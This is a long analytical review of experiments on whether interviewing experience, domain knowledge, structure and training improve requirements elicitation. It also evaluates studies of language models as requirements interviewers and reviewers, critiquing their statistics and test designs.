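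| | Recycling plant (unfamiliar) | Messaging program (familiar) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score with no experience | 28.7% | 29.2% |
| Each year of interviewing | +0.5 points | +4.4 points |
| Each year of requirements work | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Each year of software development | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Each year of professional work | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Share of the variation in scores explained (R²) | 2% | 21% |

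For the plant, none of the four kinds of experience had an effect distinguishable from zero. For the messaging program, interviewing experience seemed to help (p = .080) and professional experience seemed to do harm (p = .077). A p-value of .08 means that if the experience made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

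Because the figures are points per year, they add up quickly. Someone with no experience should find about 29% of the messaging items, or 16 of the 54. For someone with five years of interviewing and no other experience, the prediction is

29.25 + 5 × 4.43 = 51.4%,

or 28 items. If the same person also has five years of professional experience, it falls to

29.25 + 5 × 4.43 − 5 × 2.56 = 38.6%,

or 21 items. The second person is much more realistic, because anyone who has interviewed clients for five years has normally been at work for five years. A year in a job that includes interviewing is therefore worth about 1.9 points, not 4.4.

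Even the second calculation omits other requirements work, which people who interview clients usually do too. Five years of that work would add 14 points and bring the prediction to 53%. But the estimate for requirements work is the least certain of the three (p = .270), so the prediction for an ordinary analyst with five years' experience could be 39% or 53%, depending on an effect that may be zero.

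The negative figure for professional work compares people who have done the same amount of interviewing but have spent different numbers of years doing other things, so it does not mean that having a job makes people worse at interviewing. Aranda and colleagues conclude that skills from other work, such as programming or marketing, don't carry over to elicitation, which would explain an effect of zero but not a negative one.

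#### Why the estimates are weak

Only one participant in the messaging rounds had five or more years of interviewing experience, and the average was about one year. The prediction of 51% therefore depends on one person and on the assumption that each year adds as much as the last. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a year of interviewing is −0.6 to 9.4 points, so the effect of five years could be anywhere from −3 to 47 points. The four kinds of experience together did not significantly predict the messaging scores either (p = .199).

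Aranda and colleagues acknowledge that they needed about 40 people to detect even large effects and had 29, but they write that interview experience "clearly has a positive effect", which is too strong. They also say they ended the research when they had nearly enough participants and "the effects became apparent". Researchers who stop once an effect appears are more likely to mistake a chance pattern for a real one than those who fix the number of participants beforehand.

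The researchers consider self-reported years of experience the most serious threat to their results, because people may exaggerate. If some beginners claim several years, experience will look less useful than it is.

The scores also depended heavily on who played the client. In one round about the recycling plant, seven people who interviewed one researcher found 25% of the items on average, and seven who interviewed another found 51%. The second client may have been more forthcoming, or the language may have mattered, since some interviews were in Spanish and others in English. The researchers can't separate the two effects. To compensate, they subtracted 18 to 23 points from the scores of people who had met a more helpful client. On the most favourable estimate, five years of interviewing would add about the same amount, so an error in the correction could easily create or hide an effect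 of experience.

The finding that experience made no difference for the plant is based on more people, but 37 of the 88 recruits for those rounds took part in the group interviews. Aranda and colleagues noticed that only some members of each group asked questions. The others were scored on how well they listened and took notes, which is not the skill that years of interviewing should improve.

#### Fewer bad interviews?

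Aranda and colleagues suggest that experience raises the lowest scores rather than the average. They plotted analysts' scores against years of requirements work and drew a line by hand beneath the lowest ones. The line rises because the worst experienced analysts did better than the worst beginners. A client with only one project might well pay for experience, because avoiding a terrible analyst matters more to them than a slightly better average.

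The same pattern could appear even if experience had no effect, because a large group is more likely than a small one to contain the worst performer. In the plant rounds, 66 people had less than five years of requirements experience and 17 had more. If experience made no difference, the chance that the lowest score belonged to one of the 66 would still be 66/83, or 80%. The line was much flatter for professional experience, where more than half of the participants had at least five years, as one would expect if group size explains the pattern.

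The spread of the scores is better evidence, because it doesn't shrink just because a group is small. The 13 people with at least five years of interviewing averaged 43% on the plant, with a standard deviation of 9 points, while the 53 with a year or less averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of 17. The experienced interviewers were no better on average, but their scores varied less, perhaps because they had learned to avoid the worst mistakes. However, these figures are from before the corrections, and if many of the 13 came from the conference, their scores may be similar because they all heard the same client give the same answers.

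### Earlier comparisons of experienced and inexperienced analysts

Earlier experiments also found little benefit from experience. Pitts and Browne (2004) gave a laboratory problem to 54 practising analysts in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*. Agarwal and Tanniru (1990) compared students with professionals, as did Marakas and Elam (1998) in *Semantic Structuring in Analyst Acquisition and Representation of Facts in Requirements Analysis*. Niknafs and Berry asked teams of students to brainstorm in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*. The figures for the three interview experiments below come from Aranda and colleagues.

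| Experiment | Participants | Task | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts and Browne | 54 professionals, averaging 11 years' experience | Unstructured interview | Correlation of .075 between years and number of requirements (p = .59) |
| Marakas and Elam | 20 students and professionals | Interview, then a diagram of the system | Experienced people about 3% better (p = .75) |
| Agarwal and Tanniru | 30 students and professionals | Interview to extract an expert's rules | Slightly positive, not significant |
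| Niknafs and Berry | 40 teams of three students | Half an hour of brainstorming | No consistent pattern |

A correlation of .075 means that years of experience account for only about 0.6% of the variation in how many requirements people found. But all 54 analysts had worked in systems development for at least two years, so the experiment tested whether 20 years of experience are better than five, without comparing either with none. People may learn most of what practice can teach them in the first year or two.

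Pitts and Browne also found that experience influenced which "stopping rules" analysts used to decide that they had enough information. Some of these rules led to more requirements and a more complete set. So experience can change how analysts work without making much difference, on balance, to how much they find. *Differences Between Novice and Expert Systems Analysts*, by Schenk, Vitalari and Davis, likewise describes differences in how the two groups approach a requirements problem. Aranda and colleagues say that the expert analysts used more complex reasoning, but this doesn't establish that their requirements were better.

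Aranda and colleagues write in one place that requirements experience had a positive effect in the brainstorming experiment, and in another that it had a negative one. Niknafs and Berry's results fit neither description. They sorted the teams into four levels by the number of requirements projects their members had worked on, in their studies or in industry. Teams with high experience produced the largest number of relevant ideas, but teams with none came second and teams with medium experience came last. Only the difference between the high and medium levels was significant. The overall effect of experience (p = .035) disappeared when Niknafs and Berry left out two teams with unusually many relevant ideas.

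An average of more than 1.33 projects per member was enough to put a team in the top level, so the experiment compared beginners with people who had barely more experience. Years of work in the software industry had no significant effect. A score combining all three measures of experience was related to the number of innovative ideas, but teams with middling scores did best. Niknafs and Berry ran dozens of tests, so a few would probably look significant by chance. They reject the hypothesis that experience matters. The teams' education was a better predictor. Teams with more students of computer science or software engineering produced more feasible ideas, a result very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001).

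### Knowing the client's subject

An employer might care more about whether analysts know the client's business than about how long they have been interviewing. Analysts who know the business do not have to waste the client's time on elementary questions, but they can also fail to ask about things they take for granted. For example, an analyst who has always worked in offices where colleagues answer their emails may never ask the manager what happens when they don't.

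Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, had postgraduate students interview clients about one subject they knew and one they did not. They then repeated the experiment with the same students and two new subjects. Neither experiment alone showed a significant effect of knowing the subject, but together they showed a small benefit. The choice of client and the student's interview experience mattered at least as much, and training had a considerable effect. The result is hardly independent confirmation that interviewing experience helps, because it comes from the same series of experiments in Madrid and probably from some of the same students.

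The same paper reviews two other studies with contrasting findings. Hadar and colleagues found that students who knew the subject asked more specific questions. Kristensson and colleagues asked 47 people for ideas for mobile phone services. Ordinary users had more original and more valuable ideas than professional developers or computer science students, but the developers' and students' ideas were easier to build. Which knowledge is useful therefore depends partly on whether a project needs new ideas or an accurate account of what the client already does.

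Niknafs and Berry expected teams to do best if they combined people who knew the subject with people who did not, because an outsider can question what everyone else takes for granted. They needed a subject that people either knew well or did not know at all. They chose a word processor for text that mixes right-to-left and left-to-right writing, such as Hebrew or Persian with English terms in it, because computer scientists from the Middle East generally knew the problem and hardly anyone else did.

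The mix of insiders and outsiders had no significant effect on any kind of idea. Niknafs and Berry's main conclusion is nevertheless that an outsider with a background in computing improves a team, and Niknafs (2014) concludes the same in *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*. Before ideas were judged for quality, all-outsider teams had produced 32 on average and all-insider teams 24. But all the members of the outsider teams studied computer science, compared with about one in three members of the insider teams, so their education may explain the difference.

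The researchers also held one brainstorming session with four developers from one company and four outsiders. The two groups contributed about the same number of ideas, but the outsiders' ideas were more often new. Inviting an outsider to a workshop takes little effort and might reveal something, but these experiments don't establish that it usually will.

### Giving interviewers a structure

Agarwal and Tanniru obtained a much clearer result when they compared kinds of interview for building expert systems, an early form of AI that applies rules taken from human specialists. Postgraduate students who used structured interviews, with questions prepared in advance, did better than both the students and the experienced analysts who used unstructured interviews. The differences were statistically significant.

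Experience may still help people who have a structure. According to Aranda and colleagues' summary, none of the experienced analysts used the structured interview, so they might have done even better with it. The task also suited prepared questions, because each of a specialist's rules has conditions and a conclusion, and an interviewer can ask for each part in turn. Prepared questions would probably be less helpful for finding out that an assistant is worried about losing her job.

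Marakas and Elam's results also favour structure. Their participants did better with a partly structured "semantic" interview than with an unstructured one. Experience made little difference with either type of interview.

Structure may help partly because it keeps people from finishing too soon. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, Pitts and Browne found that analysts tended to stop gathering information prematurely and that a prompting tool reduced this risk. In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) developed another prompting technique from theory about how elicitation works, and remarked that surprisingly little research had measured how effective elicitation techniques are.

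Training also seems to help. Aranda and colleagues estimate that a course in requirements engineering raised scores by about 12 points, the same gain as 2.7 years of interviewing on the favourable estimate. In group interviews with the same client about the recycling plant, 16 students at the end of the course found 48% of the items on average, while the 21 conference participants found 37%. The groups probably differed in other ways, including how hard they tried, so the course may not explain the whole difference.

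#### Software that supplies the structure

Researchers have used AI to prepare interview questions and help a human interviewer follow them. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) compared two groups of graduate students, all with at least a year of experience in the software industry. The 21 interviewers in one group had no training in elicitation, but a language model wrote their scripts. During the interview, software showed them which topics they had covered and suggested follow-up questions on request. The 22 interviewers in the other group received an hour of instruction, watched two videos and wrote their own scripts. Each interviewer questioned a fellow student about a kind of app the student used regularly, such as one for booking travel.

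| | AI help, no training | Training, no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the script, out of 100 | 92.8 | 74.8 |
| Share of scripted questions covered | 86% | 69% |
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Share of goals at the most detailed level | 65.3% | 59.8% |

The interviewers with AI help covered fewer topics but examined each more closely. The closer questioning could be an advantage, because earlier research showed that interviewers often fail to follow up on an answer. But an interviewer who asks about 10 topics instead of 15 may miss an important one. Singhal and colleagues had no list of what the interviewees needed, so they could not measure which group missed more needs.

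The higher scores for the scripts are less impressive because the researchers assessed the scripts against established good practice and had instructed the language model to follow rules from the same field of research. The software also chose the topics that the interviewer already knew best and removed unfamiliar ones. This makes the interview easier but can leave out the topics on which the interviewer has the most to learn. Singhal and colleagues point out that they did not try to separate the effect of the AI from that of training. The volunteers who used the AI may also have differed from the students who took the course.

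These experiments provide better evidence for standardising part of the technique than for hiring people with long experience. However, they may exaggerate the benefit of standardising. A structured interview asks for a known kind of item, such as an expert's rules, and a researcher who scores the answers by looking for the same kind of item is unlikely to notice what the interview misses.

### Why analysts may still believe in experience

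Analysts' confidence in experience may be mistaken. An interviewer who fails to ask about something usually leaves without knowing she missed it, and when the gap causes trouble a year later, people may blame the client for changing the requirements. Aranda and colleagues note that software professionals seldom train intensively after their degrees, and that a lack of feedback can prevent people from improving. An analyst could therefore become more confident over ten years of practice without getting much better at the work.

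The experiments also leave out most situations in which experience might help. The client was available, cooperative and well prepared, and no colleague disagreed with him. Participants did not have to find out whom to interview, or notice that a project's funders and its researchers wanted different things. The problems were simple enough that most participants finished their interviews early. In one round they could interview the client a second time, but their scores for the plant did not improve, and those for the messaging program rose by only three to five points. On a real project, experience from earlier projects may help an analyst more in the second month than in the first half-hour.

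Years of experience are also a crude measure, since one analyst may interview three clients in a year and another 50. But Aranda and colleagues found no significant difference between the highest and lowest scorers in the number of projects they had worked on. They suspect that psychological or personal qualities account for much of the difference in scores, but they did not measure any.

Among people with hardly any interviewing experience, scores on the recycling plant varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Some of this variation came from the choice of client and errors in scoring, but some probably came from real differences in skill. The requirements can therefore depend heavily on who does the work, even if years of experience are a poor guide to who will do it well. An employer might learn more from giving candidates a few short test interviews, each with a list of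 things to discover, than from reading their CVs.

None of this research tests how well analysts handle values, or systems that learn from data. Aranda and colleagues excluded quality requirements, business rules and stakeholders from their lists to keep the task simple. An analyst would have earned no points for asking whether the battery plant's workers were safe or, if the researchers had scored the hospital project in the same way, for asking how many false alarms its nurses could tolerate. Agarwal and Tanniru studied a form of AI, but interviewing a specialist about rules gives an analyst little practice in asking about training data.

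## Tests of AI systems as requirements interviewers

Researchers can read every instruction they give to an AI interviewer, but they can't directly observe what an experienced analyst has learned from years of interviews. They can also change the instructions while keeping the model the same, and measure how many more requirements it finds. If a page of instructions makes a poor interviewer much better, that part of the skill can be written down, and a novice could probably use the same page. A model also draws on its training, so a good interview by a chatbot doesn't show that the instructions alone contain the skill.

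Analysts have to ask good questions, judge whether written requirements are good enough, and help people decide between conflicting needs. Researchers have tested AI systems mostly on asking questions and a little on judging requirements. None of the studies described here tests whether an AI system can help people decide between conflicting needs.

### Follow-up questions and whole interviews

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* tested how well GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chooses the next question in an interview. Four graduate students with experience in the software industry had held 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The researchers picked 20 of the students' questions and had GPT-4o write an alternative to each for the same point in the conversation. Online raters scored the questions for relevance, clarity and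 how informative an answer they would encourage. GPT-4o's questions scored 0.2 points higher than the students' on each six-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o did better when it had a specific mistake to avoid, such as accepting an unclear answer. The researchers took 14 common mistakes from earlier work and compared GPT-4o's questions with those of one analyst, who had the same list. Raters thought GPT-4o avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs. But the analyst had not taken part in the interviews, and fatigue from writing more than a hundred questions may have affected the result.

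An interviewer can't learn from a list of mistakes which one matters most at a given moment. When GPT-4o tried to avoid all 14 at once, only one of its 30 questions succeeded, according to its own assessment. That is understandable, because a short question can hardly clarify a vague answer, challenge an assumption and explore an alternative. GPT-4o's verdicts on whether a mistake had occurred matched the analyst's in 81% of cases overall, but in only 60% when the possible mistake was letting something unclear pass.

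Nobody asked an interviewee the new questions, so the raters had to guess what information the questions would elicit. Breaux and Singhal note that people trust a text more when it is easy to read, whether or not it is valid. This may favour language models, which write fluently.

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct whole interviews by text chat. In 33 interviews, participants who were mostly computer science students read a description of a role and then played the owner of a hair salon or the manager of three ski resorts. In 16 of these, the chatbot had a three-sentence prompt that told it to "bombard" the stakeholder with questions, but only one or two at a time. In the other 17, it had long guidelines drawn from research on good interviewing.

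The participants rated the interviews for common mistakes, and Korn and colleagues compared these ratings with ratings of 18 interviews that students conducted in an earlier study. The chatbot made about as many mistakes as the students. Breaux and Singhal cite this result when they write that AI makes mistakes similar to those of human interviewers. They describe the study's stakeholders as virtual agents, but the stakeholders were people playing roles. The students had received some training, so the chatbot matched trained beginners, not experienced analysts. The list of mistakes was also designed for human interviewers, and it did not include the chatbot's early tendency to ask too many questions at once.

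The long guidelines improved the chatbot's conduct. Raters disagreed 64% of the time that it had made a given mistake, compared with 59% for the short prompt. But the chatbot found more requirements with the short prompt: 61% of the 8 or 12 in each role description in full, and another 13% in part. An interviewer can therefore follow good practice more closely without learning more. The comparison is a little unfair because the short prompt was used in more of the salon interviews and the long one in more of the ski interviews. Korn and colleagues don't report how many requirements the human interviewers found, so it is unclear whether a person would do better or worse than the chatbot's 74% in full or in part.

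With the short prompt, 60% of the chatbot's questions built on earlier answers or added new ideas, compared with 43% with the long one. The chatbot suggested features such as loyalty programmes, and these suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. In one interview with the long prompt, a participant was unsure how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, so the chatbot described the steps itself. A requirement that emerges this way is partly the model's guess, much as a requirement based on introspection is partly the analyst's guess.

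Korn and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5, an older model, on transcripts of student interviews, but it produced unclear questions and once switched to another language. Training on the 10 best interviews worked better than training on 50, but worse than either prompt. A newer model trained on transcripts of skilled analysts might have given a different result.

### The experience ontology

A simulated customer lets researchers repeat the same interview while changing the interviewer's instructions. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic test built from 101 website projects. Each project starts with a brief request, such as a website for searching stocks and generating reports. A language model plays the customer, who has about six further requirements on average and reveals them only when asked. The interviewer has 20 turns and is scored on the share of these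 requirements it finds, the same kind of measure as elicitation effectiveness in the experiments on human analysts. The best of seven recent models tested with basic instructions found 32%.

The same team then built an interviewer called OntoAgent, described in *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It is built around an "experience ontology", a three-level tree of things to ask about. The top level covers broad aspects of a website (interaction, content and style). The second level lists functions such as search, and the third lists details to settle, such as how to sort the results, each with a suggested question.

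OntoAgent first ranks the branches by how relevant they seem to the customer's request. After each answer it ranks the remaining details again, picks one and writes a question that fits the conversation. If the customer doesn't want users to log in, OntoAgent drops all the questions about logging in. If several questions in a row about one aspect produce nothing, it asks whether the customer has any other needs there and, if not, moves on.

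The table compares OntoAgent with other ways of instructing the same model, GPT-5.1.

| Instructions | All hidden requirements found | Interaction | Content | Style | Score for finding them early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% | 0.09 |
| Korn's three sentences | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% | 0.49 |
| Korn's long guidelines | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Mistakes to avoid | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% | 0.48 |
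| Experience ontology | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |

The three-sentence prompt tripled the share of requirements that the model found. Part of the gain may come from persistence, since the prompt includes an instruction to bombard the customer with questions. With the long guidelines, the model again found no more requirements than with the short prompt, and it found them later. In the last column, a requirement found in turn *i* counts for 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so it is worth 1 in the first turn, 0.5 in the third and 0.25 in the fifteenth. The total is then divided by the best possible score. An interviewer that begins with introductions and general questions, as the guidelines recommend, will do badly on this measure even if a real customer would appreciate that approach.

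Six other models given the ontology found between 55% and 68% of the requirements, so even the weakest did much better than the best model with basic instructions. This is good evidence that, for ordinary websites, much of an interviewer's skill is knowing what to ask about, and that this knowledge can be written down.

Calling the tree's contents "experience" is misleading, because they are closer to a detailed checklist. Experts supplied the three top headings, and a language model derived the rest from written descriptions of other websites. Jin and colleagues argue that experienced analysts implicitly follow a structure of this kind, but they didn't record what any analyst knew.

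The ontology's headings also match the three categories into which the team had sorted the test's hidden requirements: interaction, content and style. The team built the ontology and the test from separate parts of one collection of website projects, so OntoAgent had not seen the answers, but the ontology indicated what kinds of answers to look for. The ontology did slightly better than the list of mistakes on interaction and slightly worse on content. Nearly all of its advantage came from style, which the other interviewers hardly asked about.

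A reminder to ask about a neglected subject is useful, and a human interviewer could use the same tree on paper. But somebody would first have to work out the right headings for a tree about a hospital alarm. A tree built from other offices' specifications would probably not include the question of whether the director's diary overrides everyone else's.

#### What a simulated customer leaves out

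Annotators created the hidden requirements by removing some of the details from complete descriptions of websites. Each hidden requirement was therefore something somebody had already put into words, unlike tacit knowledge.

The simulated customer is also unusually easy to interview. When a second model judges that a question concerns one of the remaining requirements, the customer's instructions then include that requirement. The customer doesn't deliberately contradict itself, forget last month's problems or worry about losing its job. But it never volunteers information, which makes it harder to interview than many people in that respect.

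If a question matches none of the hidden requirements, the customer politely says she doesn't care about the subject. A question about whether blind visitors can use the website, or how long it should keep visitors' personal data, gets no credit and uses up a turn unless the annotators listed that subject. The test can therefore penalise an interviewer for asking about the values of people other than the customer.

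Jin and colleagues checked the simulation by replaying 33 earlier interviews and comparing its answers with those of "real users". The two mostly agreed on when to reveal a requirement, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But 15 of the interviews were about a salon and 18 about ski resorts, the same numbers as in Korn's study. The real users were therefore probably Korn's participants playing roles, and the check shows only that the simulation behaves much like someone who has just read a role description.

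In OntoAgent's one trial with people, six students played stakeholders in the salon and ski scenarios and tried four AI interviewers. They rated OntoAgent's effectiveness 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the next best. The students were describing needs they didn't have. The researchers report the students' ratings but not how many requirements each interviewer found.

### Helping a human interviewer

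Singhal and colleagues compared untrained interviewers who had AI help with trained interviewers who had none. Interviewees talked about kinds of apps they used themselves, so nobody needed a role description. The AI's scripts scored higher overall, but the trained students put their topics in a more sensible order.

The interviewers' reactions suggest that software can take over tracking topics more easily than thinking of follow-up questions or building rapport. Of those who had AI help, 86% found it useful to see which topics they had already covered, 48% found the suggested follow-up questions useful, and 29% thought the system helped them build rapport. They used 28 of 140 suggestions word for word. The suggestions often appeared after the conversation had moved on, so faster software would probably be more useful.

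Interviews with AI help were also much longer, averaging 55 interviewer turns compared with 32. They yielded fewer goals per turn but more in total, 48 compared with 39, though the difference in total could be due to chance. AI help may therefore have brought out more detail simply because the interviews were longer. With the same number of turns, the trained students might have found as much or more.

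### Writing requirements up and judging them

AI systems can also work on what people have already said. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared four ways of producing a specification for a fictitious organisation whose room bookings kept clashing. Six software professionals worked in two groups of three. Two requirements specialists then scored the four documents, apparently out of five, on qualities derived from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 standard.

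| Who discussed the problem | Who wrote the document | Completeness | Clarity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | The group itself | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| First group, same discussion | A language model, from the transcript | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second group, on an online platform | The platform's GPT-4.1 writing tool | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Nobody | A language model, from the description of the problem | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

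The first two rows make the fairest comparison because both are based on the same discussion. The model's document was clearer and apparently more complete. The group may have left out things its members had said, or the model may have added plausible requirements that nobody had mentioned. The scores don't show which happened, and the difference would matter a great deal to a client.

Salgado Neto and colleagues conclude that AI works best when it can draw on human discussion. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Adding the discussion raised the model's overall quality score by half a point, which means that one specialist gave one point more. The participants also worked only from the written description, with no actual users to learn from, so the model was able to score well by inventing sensible requirements for a typical booking system.

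An AI system's ability to judge requirements is harder to test because experts disagree. In *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026) picked 20 requirements for a system that tracks surgical instruments, all of which three AI models had disagreed on, and 21 systems engineers judged whether each was acceptable. The share of engineers who found a problem with a requirement ranged from 10% to 84%.

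Levy and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with individual engineers in 85% of comparisons, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 agreed in 45% and 48%. The 85% figure can't be right as described, because even a model that always gave the majority's answer would have matched only 273 of the 394 individual judgements in the paper's table, or 69%. The figure would fit agreement with the majority on 17 of the 20 requirements. But the majority found fault with 18 of them, so a program that rejected every requirement would have scored 90%.

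All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would probably do better, but the choice of test would still matter. A fair test would include many good requirements, so that a model couldn't score well by flagging every requirement, and it would compare the reasons for each verdict. Levy and colleagues found that models and engineers sometimes agreed that a requirement needed revision but gave different reasons. The models emphasised broken rules of form, while the engineers emphasised ambiguity and missing context.

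The researchers also left out whether a requirement was correct, because judging that takes knowledge of the field. Their test was therefore closer to verification than to validation, and a model could approve a clear, testable requirement for the wrong system.

### Conflicting needs, values and live projects

Levy and colleagues recommend leaving trade-offs to engineers, but didn't test how well engineers or models handle them. In the room-booking study, the groups set priorities themselves and the AI wrote up the result. In the website test, the simulated customers had no one to disagree with.

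Such decisions would be difficult to score because there may be no agreed answer to compare them with. Researchers could more easily test whether an AI interviewer detects a conflict and takes it to the right people. For example, it could interview a research funder who regards biological samples as public property, and then a scientist who wants to keep the details secret until publication. The interviewer would pass if it reported the disagreement to whoever had the authority to settle it, and fail if it wrote a compromise that neither side had accepted.

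None of these studies set out to elicit values. The closest case is the moral graph project, in which a language model interviewed members of the public, but the researchers didn't compare the model with a human interviewer. None of the AI interviewers or assistants described here worked on a live project either. The people Singhal and colleagues interviewed were the most like real stakeholders, since they had used such apps and could complain from experience, but nobody built what they asked for.
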